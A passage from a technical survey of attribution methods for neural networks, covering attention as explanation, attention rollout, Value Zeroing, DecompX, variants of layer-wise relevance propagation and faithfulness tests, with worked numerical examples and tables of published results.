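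In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the rest. The model computes its attention with parameters that it learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace adjusted the fractions directly, and separately for each text. For an average movie review, their search could vary 179 numbers and had to preserve only one output, so its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

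They proposed four tests of their own:

- They retrained the models with equal attention on every word. On two news datasets, accuracy barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them, by the F1 measure), so these datasets say little about attention either way. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the original models from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies by chance. It was stable for short movie reviews but already fairly arbitrary for patients without diabetes.
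- They gave the attention fractions to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On long movie reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal fractions, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.905 with the ones from the recurrent model.
- They trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. This worked, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. When they gave these alternative fractions to the simpler network, its score on long reviews fell to 0.700.

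The third and fourth tests make it hard to argue that attention is arbitrary. But the fourth also confirms part of the original criticism, since it shows that one can train a model to predict equally well with different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that no one should treat attention as the one true explanation.

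The correlation test is weaker than both sides assumed. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that several established attribution methods often disagree with each other, so a low correlation doesn't show which method is wrong. Lopardo and colleagues note that both sides also relied mainly on experiments, whose results vary with the task.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word, and compared cases where the model obeyed with cases where it didn't. Where the pull toward the forbidden word was strongest, the model gave the word's mention in the instruction 1.2% of its attention when it obeyed and 1.1% when it failed. "Do not" got 0.6% in both cases. These averages didn't show why the model obeyed in some cases and failed in others. The paper describes attention as a routing signal, which shows where information can flow from but not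 what the model does with it.

### Attention rollout

Transformers add a difficulty that the recurrent models didn't have. After a few layers, the residual stream at each position contains information from many tokens, so attention to position 2 in layer 10 is not attention to the second word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with this by following the attention all the way down to the input. Let $\bar a^{(l)}$ be the matrix of attention fractions in layer $l$, averaged over the heads, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. Attention rollout is then

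$$A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\,\bar a^{(l)}+\tfrac12\,I,\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(0)}=I$$

The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. Multiplying the matrices adds up all the paths from an input token to a position in layer $l$, with each path weighted by the product of the fractions along it.

To test this, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, as in the example of "report" and "has". They compared its attention with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" token. The rank correlation in the last layer was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The result was much weaker for a DistilBERT model trained on movie reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

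Both of these models let every position attend to every other. In models that generate text from left to right, rollout favors the first tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. In a text of two tokens, the first can attend only to itself. If the second always splits its attention evenly between the two, its row in $A^{(l)}$ is $(0.25,\,0.75)$, so a quarter of its remaining credit moves to the first token in every layer. After twelve layers the second token keeps $0.75^{12}$, about 3%, even though it never attended more to the first token than to itself. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to.

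Rollout also leaves out most of the network. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that it omits the value vectors and the MLP blocks. The original formula includes the residual stream but always gives it a weight of one half, regardless of the actual sizes of the residual vector and the attention output added to it. Because the formula doesn't depend on the model's output, rollout gives the same scores for "has" as for "have". It also can't show that a word counted against the prediction.

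### Counting the values

A single head with two tokens is enough to show why the values matter. Suppose the head gives the first token 0.8 of its attention and the second 0.2, and that each value is a single number, 1 for the first token and 5 for the second. The head's output is

$$0.8\times1+0.2\times5=0.8+1.0=1.8$$

The second token gets a quarter as much attention but contributes more.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which measures this by experiment. It sets one token's value vector to zero in one layer, leaves the queries, keys and attention fractions unchanged, and recomputes the layer's output at another position. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new output vectors, which depends on the angle between them. The score covers the whole layer because the vectors are compared after the MLP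 block. In the example, zeroing the first value would lower the head's output by 0.8, and zeroing the second would lower it by 1.0.

Deleting a token has a different effect from zeroing its value. If the first token were deleted, softmax would give all the attention to the second, and the head's output would rise from 1.8 to 5. So the first token contributes $+0.8$ to the sum, but its leave-one-out score is $1.8-5=-3.2$. Both numbers are correct. Value Zeroing measures the token's contribution with the attention weights held fixed, while leave-one-out also includes the token's effect on those weights.

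Value Zeroing scores one layer at a time, so its users still need something like rollout to combine the layers, and a cosine distance doesn't show which output a change favors. DecompX (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by splitting the residual stream itself. It writes the vector at each position $i$ as a sum of parts, one for each input token $k$:

$$x_i=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

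At the start, each position has only its own token's part. DecompX then passes each part through the network separately. Attention mixes the parts using the model's own attention weights, which DecompX treats as constants. DecompX has to approximate at each MLP neuron, because the neuron's non-linear function $g$ applies to the sum of the parts rather than to each one. If the sum is $z$, DecompX multiplies every part by $g(z)/z$, so that the new parts add up to $g(z)$. For a ReLU neuron, this leaves the parts unchanged when their sum is positive, as with 3 and $-1$, and sets them all to zero when it is negative, as with 1 and $-3$.

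After the last layer, DecompX applies the output matrix to each part, which gives every token a positive or negative score for every possible output. This takes more memory because each position stores one vector per input token.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does a similar accounting in the opposite direction. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for image classifiers. It starts with the logit to be explained, whose value is the total relevance, and passes this amount back through the network one layer at a time. The guiding principle is conservation, which means that no layer creates or destroys relevance:

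$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)}=\sum_j R_j^{(l)}$$

This is the completeness property applied to every layer, with zero in place of the baseline output.

Conservation alone doesn't say who gets how much. For a linear step $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$, the usual choice is the epsilon rule, which divides the relevance in proportion to what each input added to the sum:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

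Suppose a neuron has inputs 1 and 2 with weights 3 and $-1$, and a bias of 1. The inputs contribute 3 and $-2$, so with the bias $z=2$. If the relevance arriving from the layer above is also 2, the inputs get 3 and $-2$ and the bias gets 1. The small number $\varepsilon$ limits how large these shares can get when $z$ is close to zero because the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

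When a function acts on one number at a time, as the ReLU does, its single input gets all the relevance. A variant called the gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) needed this rule for image transformers, where the epsilon rule gave noisy results, but not for language models.

In practice, LRP takes about as much work as a backward pass. Define $c_j=R_j/z_j$, the relevance per unit of activation. With a negligible $\varepsilon$, the epsilon rule becomes

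$$c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j$$

This is how an ordinary backward pass carries a gradient through a linear layer, so the software can run a backward pass with a few altered derivatives and multiply the result by the input, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does for models that forecast time series. At a neuron, the altered derivative is $g(z)/z$, the same factor DecompX uses.

For a ReLU, this factor equals the true slope. LRP with the epsilon rule therefore gives the same scores as gradient times input in a plain ReLU network, if the biases keep their share of the relevance. In a transformer, the interesting differences between the two methods come from attention, normalization and activation functions smoother than the ReLU.

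### Holding attention fixed or sharing the credit

Attention multiplies activations by activations, so the epsilon rule doesn't apply directly. In the head's output $O=\sum_j a_jv_j$, both the fractions $a_j$ and the values $v_j$ depend on the text. Applying the rule once to the fractions and once to the values would assign the full relevance to each, doubling the total.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proposed the simplest solution, which later papers call CP-LRP (for conservative propagation). It treats the attention fractions as constants, so the head is a linear function of the values and the epsilon rule assigns all the relevance to them. In the two-token example, if the head's output has a relevance of 1.8, the first value gets 0.8 and the second 1.0, the same numbers as for Value Zeroing. CP-LRP and DecompX hold the same quantities constant, so their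 token scores for a whole network should differ only in how they treat biases and $\varepsilon$.

No attribution passes back to the queries and keys, so a word whose only role is to direct a head's attention receives none through that head, and neither do the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

Achtibat and colleagues wanted to include that part of the mechanism. Their method, AttnLRP, gives half the relevance of each product $a_jv_j$ to the fraction and half to the value. One justification comes from Shapley values. If zero means absence, a product vanishes when either factor is missing, so the two factors deserve equal credit. For an output vector with entries $O_p$, the fraction $a_j$ gets

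$$R_{a_j}=\sum_p\frac{a_j\,v_{jp}}{2\,O_p+\varepsilon}\,R_{O_p}$$

and each entry of the value vector gets the matching half. The halves that belong to the fractions then go through the softmax. Write $s_j$ for the attention score of token $j$ before the softmax. The rule is

$$R_{s_j}=s_j\Big(R_{a_j}-a_j\sum_m R_{a_m}\Big)$$

which comes from replacing the softmax with a straight-line approximation at the current scores. Finally, each score is a product of a query and a key, and these again get half each.

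In the example, fractions of 0.8 and 0.2 result from scores of $\ln4\approx1.386$ and 0. The values get 0.4 and 0.5, and so do the fractions. For the first score, the softmax rule gives

$$R_{s_1}=1.386\times(0.4-0.8\times0.9)=1.386\times(-0.32)\approx-0.44$$

The second score is zero, so its relevance is zero too. The sign is negative because raising the first score would draw attention away from the token with the larger value and lower the head's output.

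The fractions had a total relevance of 0.9, but the scores received $-0.44$, so 1.34 is missing. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a bias term that represents everything the straight-line approximation can't attribute to the scores. They argue that the softmax needs this term because it doesn't return zero when its inputs are zero. For example, two scores of zero give 0.5 and 0.5. Following Bach and colleagues, they treat the bias as an extra neuron and count its relevance as preserved. The total is then $0.9-0.44+1.34=1.8$, but conservation in this sense doesn't mean that the token scores add up to the logit.

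There is another complication. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting $\ln4$ from both changes neither the fractions nor the head's output. The scores are now 0 and $-1.386$, and the rule gives

$$R_{s_1}=0,\qquad R_{s_2}=-1.386\times(0.5-0.2\times0.9)\approx-0.44$$

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fraction | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value | 1 | 5 |
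| Contribution to the output | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| CP-LRP, relevance of the value | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| AttnLRP, relevance of the value | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| AttnLRP, relevance of the fraction | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| AttnLRP, relevance of the score | −0.44 | 0 |
| The same after subtracting $\ln 4$ from both scores | 0 | −0.44 |

The negative relevance has moved from one token's score to the other's. Other shifts divide the relevance differently; subtracting 10, for example, gives about $+2.76$ and $-3.20$. The total is always $-0.44$, so the head's preference for the first token has a definite relevance, but how that relevance is split between the two scores depends on an arbitrary constant.

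This doesn't always change the input tokens' scores. If the shift comes from a bias vector in the keys, the epsilon rule assigns the extra relevance to that bias, and the token scores stay the same (again with a negligible $\varepsilon$). The scores inside the head still need careful interpretation.

Strict conservation, which leaves no relevance to a bias, can make the relevances grow out of control. Earlier versions of LRP enforced it either by sharing the missing relevance equally among the scores or by assigning each score the relevance of its fraction. In the example, the second option would give the second score a relevance of 0.5 although the score itself is zero, and the next step has to divide by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues give an example in which Llama 2-7b answers a question about how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest. With either strict version, the relevances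 grew to around $10^{15}$ and the result looked like random noise, whereas they stayed between $-4$ and 4 with AttnLRP and CP-LRP. AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct number in the text, while CP-LRP put much of the relevance on the token that marks the start of the sequence.

The choice between the two methods depends on whether a rough account of where a head attends is better than none. AttnLRP's straight-line approximation is reasonable for small changes. In the example, it predicts that the output would rise from 1.8 to about 2.7 if the first score fell to zero, and the true value is 3. The approximation can be far off when a token is removed. You et al. give a case where all the scores are large and similar, so attention looks flat and the slopes provide little information, even though removing a single input could have a large effect.

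The evidence for preferring AttnLRP to CP-LRP is mixed. Achtibat et al. asked models questions about a passage and checked whether the token with the highest score was part of the correct answer. For Mixtral 8x7b, it was in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, it was in 94% and 91%. They attribute the large gap in Mixtral to the additional softmax and multiplication steps used to choose between alternative MLP blocks. The test assumes that the model relies only on the answer's own words, which they acknowledge isn't quite true. However, You et al. found that CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out in BERT, and that AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order in which a network multiplies three numbers.

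Comparisons with older results also need care. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the early CP-LRP code applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and omitted the MLPs' activation functions.

### Normalization layers

Normalization poses a problem for any method based on slopes. Doubling every entry of the residual stream leaves its normalized version practically unchanged, because the divisor doubles too. So if one approximates the layer with a straight line at the current input, the entries seem to contribute almost nothing in total. Ali and colleagues calculated that the bias term absorbs a fraction

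$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\varepsilon}$$

of the relevance, where $\varepsilon$ is now the small constant that the layer adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a variance of 1 and the common choice $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, about one millionth is left for the inputs. A few such layers would wipe out the explanation.

They treated the divisor as a constant, so each entry keeps its relevance. The remaining steps, such as subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, are linear and follow the epsilon rule. AttnLRP also treats the divisor as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues give this shortcut a formal basis by deriving it from an approximation at zero instead of at the current input.

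Holding the divisor constant has a similar drawback to freezing attention. A token that adds a very long vector to the stream increases the divisor and so shrinks everything else in the stream, but the attribution doesn't count this effect.

### Relevance inside the network

LRP computes a relevance for every activation during its backward pass, so a single pass also scores the neurons. Achtibat and colleagues used this on Phi-1.5, a small language model, with the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model completes with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified neuron 3948 in layer 17 as relevant. This neuron responds to texts about cold weather, and its row in $W_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, promotes words such as "freezing" and "Arctic". Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another neuron connected with sweets. The model then wrote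 that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

Here attribution led to particular weights, but relevance only identified a neuron that mattered for one output. To find out what the neuron does, Achtibat and colleagues had to look at its weights and the texts that activate it. The candy store output is also weak evidence for the relevance ranking, because amplifying a neuron for sweets could change the output whether or not the cold-weather neuron had mattered.

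### Positions and individual operations

The rules so far assign all the relevance to words, but a model also uses word order. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argued that existing versions of LRP for transformers lose the relevance that belongs to position. Their method treats each input as a pair, a token and its position, and assigns some of the relevance to each of the two.

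In older models, this is simple. The model adds a position vector $P_i$ to the token's embedding $E_i$, and the epsilon rule divides the relevance of the sum $z_i$ entry by entry:

$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}\,R(z_i)$$

If an entry of the token embedding is 1, the matching entry of the position embedding is 3, and their sum has a relevance of 2, then the token's share is 0.5 and the position's is 1.5. Counting only the token's share would leave out three quarters of the relevance.

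Llama and many other current models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the attention scores reflect the distance between tokens. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as one of two factors in a product and give it half the relevance of the rotated query or key. They do this in each layer, because every layer applies the rotation again. This step only works if relevance reaches the queries and keys, so CP-LRP can't use it.

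The researchers tested the scores on Llama 3-8B by removing or restoring tokens in order of their scores and measuring how well the output held up. An error measure improved by about 8% over AttnLRP on multiple-choice questions and 3% on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. Position scores alone did about as well as AttnLRP, which suggests that position carries a large share of the signal. But the two kinds of score may overlap, since a rotation gets relevance only through the query or key it acts on.

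Each token's final score is the sum of only the positive contributions. Bakish and colleagues found that this worked better, but the scores no longer add up to the logit and can't show evidence against the output.

A more practical obstacle is that most LRP software needs rules for each type of layer. The AttnLRP software uses a modified copy of every model family it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which instead has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and applies them to whatever computation graph the model produces.

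The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For a sum $c=a+b$, both derivatives are 1, so the software doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between the two inputs. When DynamicLRP reaches such a step, it creates a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and continues through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then calculates the postponed shares and passes them through the steps it has already visited, without traversing the graph again.

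Lee and Millan Arias tested the system on 15 architectures, including the speech model Whisper and Mamba, a language model without attention. The system's rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in the architectures' graphs. On questions about a passage, the highest-scoring token matched the answer in 93.7% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.

Even when a method has a rule for every operation, the scores depend on which rules it uses. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting the relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values. If $a=3$, $b=-1$ and the sum has a relevance of 2, this gives 1.5 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$, while the epsilon rule gives 3 and $-1$. Both rules conserve the total, but only the epsilon rule scores $b$ as counting against the output.

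## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Conservation can't show which of two LRP rules is right, so researchers test attributions by experiment. An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model does. To test this, researchers usually use the scores to choose a change to the input, such as removing the highest-scoring words, and check whether the output responds as the scores imply.

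### Faithfulness and plausibility

People often judge an attribution by its plausibility, meaning whether it highlights the words they would have picked themselves. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive, and an attribution gives its highest score to "the" instead of "great". Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) point out in *Explanation Bias is a Product* that the method may have failed, or the model may actually rely on "the". If the model does rely on it, the strange attribution is the useful one, and a plausible highlight on "great" would hide a fault in the model.

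An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. Kamp and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on more data usually made attributions more plausible but not more faithful. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that when a model generates a long answer, a sentence in the prompt can match the answer in meaning without having influenced it.

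### Deleting and restoring tokens

A deletion curve shows how a model's output changes as we remove tokens in order from the highest attribution score to the lowest. In an invented example, a classifier gives "A gripping clever film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Either adjective is nearly enough on its own, so removing "gripping" only lowers the probability to 0.90, while removing both adjectives lowers it to 0.55. With no words left, the probability is 0.50.

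Suppose one attribution ranks the words "gripping", "clever", "film", "A", and another ranks them "gripping", "film", "clever", "A".

| Tokens removed | "gripping", "clever", "film", "A" | "gripping", "film", "clever", "A" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area under the curve | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The area comes from joining the points with straight lines. For the ranking that puts both adjectives first, it is

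$$\tfrac14\Big(\tfrac{0.95}{2}+0.90+0.55+0.50+\tfrac{0.50}{2}\Big)\approx 0.67$$

A smaller area is better, because the probability fell sooner.

An insertion curve starts with no tokens and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better. If "gripping" alone gives 0.85, the two adjectives together give 0.93, and "gripping film" gives 0.90, the areas are 0.864 and 0.856. Insertion hardly distinguishes the rankings that deletion separated clearly, because one adjective is enough to keep the prediction, but both must be removed to destroy it.

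Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply the same two ideas to a fixed set of top-scoring tokens, $r$. Writing $p$ for the probability of the class in question, Kamp and colleagues define them as

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without those tokens. A faithful selection should have low sufficiency, since the selected tokens alone preserve the output, and high comprehensiveness. For "gripping" alone, the values are 0.10 and 0.05. For both adjectives, they are 0.02 and 0.40. Judged by comprehensiveness alone, "gripping" looks unimportant, which is the weakness of leave-one-out again.

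The direction of these measures varies between papers, so readers have to check it each time. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, a faithful explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. The paper also describes a redundancy that the toy example lacks. Removing the relevant sentences from a prompt has a limited effect on the answer, whichever method chose them, because a language model can write plausible text from memory. The information is in both the prompt and the weights, and a deletion test can't detect the copy in the weights.

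### Tests with known answers

Another way to test attributions is to choose a task where the right attribution seems obvious, which doesn't require deleting anything. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses subject-verb agreement, as in "report" and "has", in 29,000 examples of real text. Each method explains the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, so anything that favors both forms equally cancels out. The test counts only cases where the model chose the right verb form, and an attribution passes if the subject is among its two highest-scoring tokens.

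The comparison includes ALTI-Logit, which divides the logit among the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. It traces the attention blocks' shares back to the tokens, holding the attention fractions fixed, but doesn't trace the MLPs' shares.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
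| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP did far better than the other methods on Llama, but worse than both ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP on GPT-2. The same methods did best on larger versions of the two models. The researchers could not explain the reversal, since the two architectures have mostly similar parts. Gradient times input was no better than random on GPT-2 small.

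Known answers can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark of this kind took the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting this raised one accuracy measure for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81. Even with correct answers, the test strictly measures whether an attribution agrees with grammar about which word should determine the verb form. The model might get the form right from another cue, and a faithful attribution would then fail the test. This is less of a concern for a model that handles hard sentences well.

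Kamp and colleagues avoided that assumption by using a task with nothing to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of periods and commas, gave them random labels, and fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 of them. As expected, the models performed at chance level. No position or punctuation mark helps predict the label, so over many test sequences each should receive the highest score about equally often.

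On ModernBERT, the plain gradient gave much higher scores to tokens at the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients scored positions more evenly but gave periods higher scores than commas. Across ten training runs for each model, the patterns for all six methods were too regular to be random noise. ModernBERT was not less biased overall than BERT, and a model with more bias toward positions tended to have less bias toward particular tokens. The method that disagreed most with the others was also the most biased, both in this experiment and in a second one with real English sentences.

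Some of this bias may come from the networks rather than the attribution methods. A classifier trained on random labels may still be more sensitive to the first token. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with an even distribution mixes the two sources. But different methods gave different patterns on the same trained model, so those differences must come from the methods.

### Why the rankings disagree

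No method wins throughout the recent comparisons, and faults in the metrics are part of the reason. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious one in a pair of popular measures called Soft-NS and Soft-NC. These are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that use the scores themselves rather than just their order. To test sufficiency, the software keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, between 0 and 1, and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's original output probabilities and the new ones, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

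$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

If zeroing everything moves the output by 0.8 and the partial masking moves it by 0.6, the score is 0.25.

Soft-NS is flawed because a method that assigns higher scores keeps more of the text. On movie reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, integrated gradients 18 and Value Zeroing 8. Random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, better than every established method tested, including integrated gradients (0.089) and Value Zeroing (0.032).

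Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens, $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep 1.11 tokens on average. To compare them with a method that keeps 1.7 tokens, we can take their square roots, which are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

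The corrected test covered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on five datasets, three with classification or yes/no questions and two with open-ended writing. Random scores now came last on sufficiency for both models, which suggests that the correction works. No attribution method came first for both models. DeepLIFT had the highest average for Llama (0.505, against 0.427 for random scores), while gradient times input and the plain gradient tied for first on Mistral (0.467 against 0.365).

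Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. It weights each token's value vector by the gradient and by how well the token's key matches the query. Its lead on Llama, 0.919 to DeepLIFT's 0.887, depends on a single dataset of yes/no questions that accounts for most of these averages. Without that dataset, Value Zeroing and raw attention score about 0.57 each, and Grad-ELLM scores 0.55. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM's average of 0.520 was close to the 0.499 for random scores. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by picking the setting that did best on these metrics.

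They also used the same tools to run ordinary deletion and insertion tests on Llama and Mistral, counting how often the predicted class flipped. A different method did best in each of the four tests. On Llama, Value Zeroing did best at deletion and DeepLIFT at insertion. On Mistral, the best methods were raw attention and the plain gradient.

The results also depend on whether attention can change during the test. In one variant, Huang and Chan masked the embeddings but kept the attention fractions from the original text. Gradient times input, the plain gradient and DeepLIFT then did well on sufficiency, and no method clearly led on comprehensiveness. Value Zeroing differs from leave-one-out in the same way, since it also keeps the attention fractions fixed.

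#### Noiser and Layer-wise Target Propagation

The retention problem casts doubt on results that otherwise look decisive. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) attribute outputs by adding random noise to one token's embedding at a time. For each token, they search for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. They then apply the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and record how far the probability of the original output falls. They compare Noiser with nine other methods on six models, from Qwen2-0.5B to Gemma-2-9B, and three tasks: completing facts, linking distant words and continuing biographies.

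Noiser had the best faithfulness score in all 18 combinations of model and task. On the facts task, it averaged 1.81, while the next best method, gradient times input, averaged 0.59. (These are logarithms of the ratio to a random baseline, so zero means no better than random.) But the faithfulness score, which is the sum of Soft-NS and Soft-NC, doesn't control for how much text each method keeps, so some of Noiser's lead could come from the size of its attribution scores. Comparing with random attribution scores doesn't fix this, because they keep an unusually large amount of text. Huang and Chan did not include Noiser in their comparison.

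Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave the top-scoring half of each prompt's words to a larger Llama model and had it predict the original completion. It was correct 51% of the time with words selected by plain leave-one-out, which they call occlusion, and 45% with words selected by Noiser. They present this as a measure of plausibility. The second model can predict "basketball" from "LeBron James" regardless of how the first model produced it.

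Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, instead used hard removal, replacing whole embeddings with zeros. Their method, LTP, starts from the output token's column of the unembedding matrix and propagates this vector back through the network in a single backward pass. Like AttnLRP, it assigns credit to queries and keys as well as values, and it uses the same approximation of the softmax. The evaluation measures the area under the curve when the top tokens are removed (disruption, where lower is better) and when only they remain (recovery, where higher is better). The total score is recovery minus disruption.

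| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Facts | Questions about a passage | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP, total | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Best other method, total | 19.6 (last-layer attention) | 72.4 (mean attention) | 11.9 (last-layer attention) |
| LTP, disruption | 5.8 | 17.7 | 69.3 |
| Lowest disruption by another method | 5.3 (last-layer attention) | 17.1 (mean attention) | 79.7 (last-layer attention) |

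LTP had the best total on all three tasks, with the largest margin on movie reviews, where many words carry the sentiment. On the other two tasks, simple attention scores were slightly better at finding tokens whose removal hurts. The comparison omits AttnLRP, the established method most similar to LTP, so it doesn't show whether LTP improves on AttnLRP. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may produce artifacts. They checked their rankings against another kind of intervention for attention heads, but not for input tokens.

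#### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

In image models, the ranking of attribution methods can depend on the model's architecture. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on a convolutional network and seven kinds of vision transformer, using the same 1,000 images. One measure, faithfulness correlation, changes random groups of pixels and compares each group's total attribution score with the change in output. All the averages fell between $-0.07$ and 0.09, whereas results for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. A statistical test found no significant difference between the methods ($p=0.57$). The study used 20 random groups per image rather than the default 100, so more sampling might reveal differences.

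On another faithfulness measure, Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their average gradient, scored $+0.23$ on the convolutional network ResNet-50 but $-0.09$ on the transformer MaxViT-S.

The clearest differences came from checking whether the highest-scoring pixel lay inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM succeeded 98% of the time on ResNet-50 but 55% on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified form of attention without softmax. A randomly chosen pixel would succeed about 61% of the time because the boxes are large. Between pairs of networks, the average rank correlation of the methods was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that no family of methods works on every architecture. However, the box test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a network may recognize a boat partly by the water around it.

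### Inputs the model never saw

In almost all of these tests, as in removal methods, the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model has not been trained to respond sensibly to such inputs. If the probability drops after a word is deleted, the word may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to a strange input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) sharpened this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its prior assumptions and its random initial weights. Both then influence the explanation, which readers expect to reflect the evidence in the text. In the toy example, suppose a second classifier agrees with the first on every real sentence but gives 0.90 instead of 0.55 when both adjectives are missing. The comprehensiveness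 of the two adjectives is then 0.05 for the second classifier, compared with 0.40 for the first.

If an attribution method and the metric used to evaluate it remove features in the same way, the method can score well by predicting how the model responds to their artificial removal. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of replacing features and found that some produce more unusual inputs than others. They also proposed a change to training intended to make explanations and metrics better match people's expectations.

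Gentler changes help, but they still produce unnatural inputs. Noiser limits the amount of noise so that the prediction stays the same, but the noisy embeddings don't correspond to real words. Soft-NS and Soft-NC avoid a hard cut-off between kept and removed words, but each run still replaces whole embeddings with zeros. Huang and Chan concede that controlling the amount of retained text doesn't make the altered inputs natural.

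### Training a model so that the tests are valid

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs responded to the objection by changing the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a faithful attribution by two conditions, which they call agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention on the logit to within some tolerance $\xi$:

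$$|\Delta\ell-\widehat{\Delta\ell}|\le\xi$$

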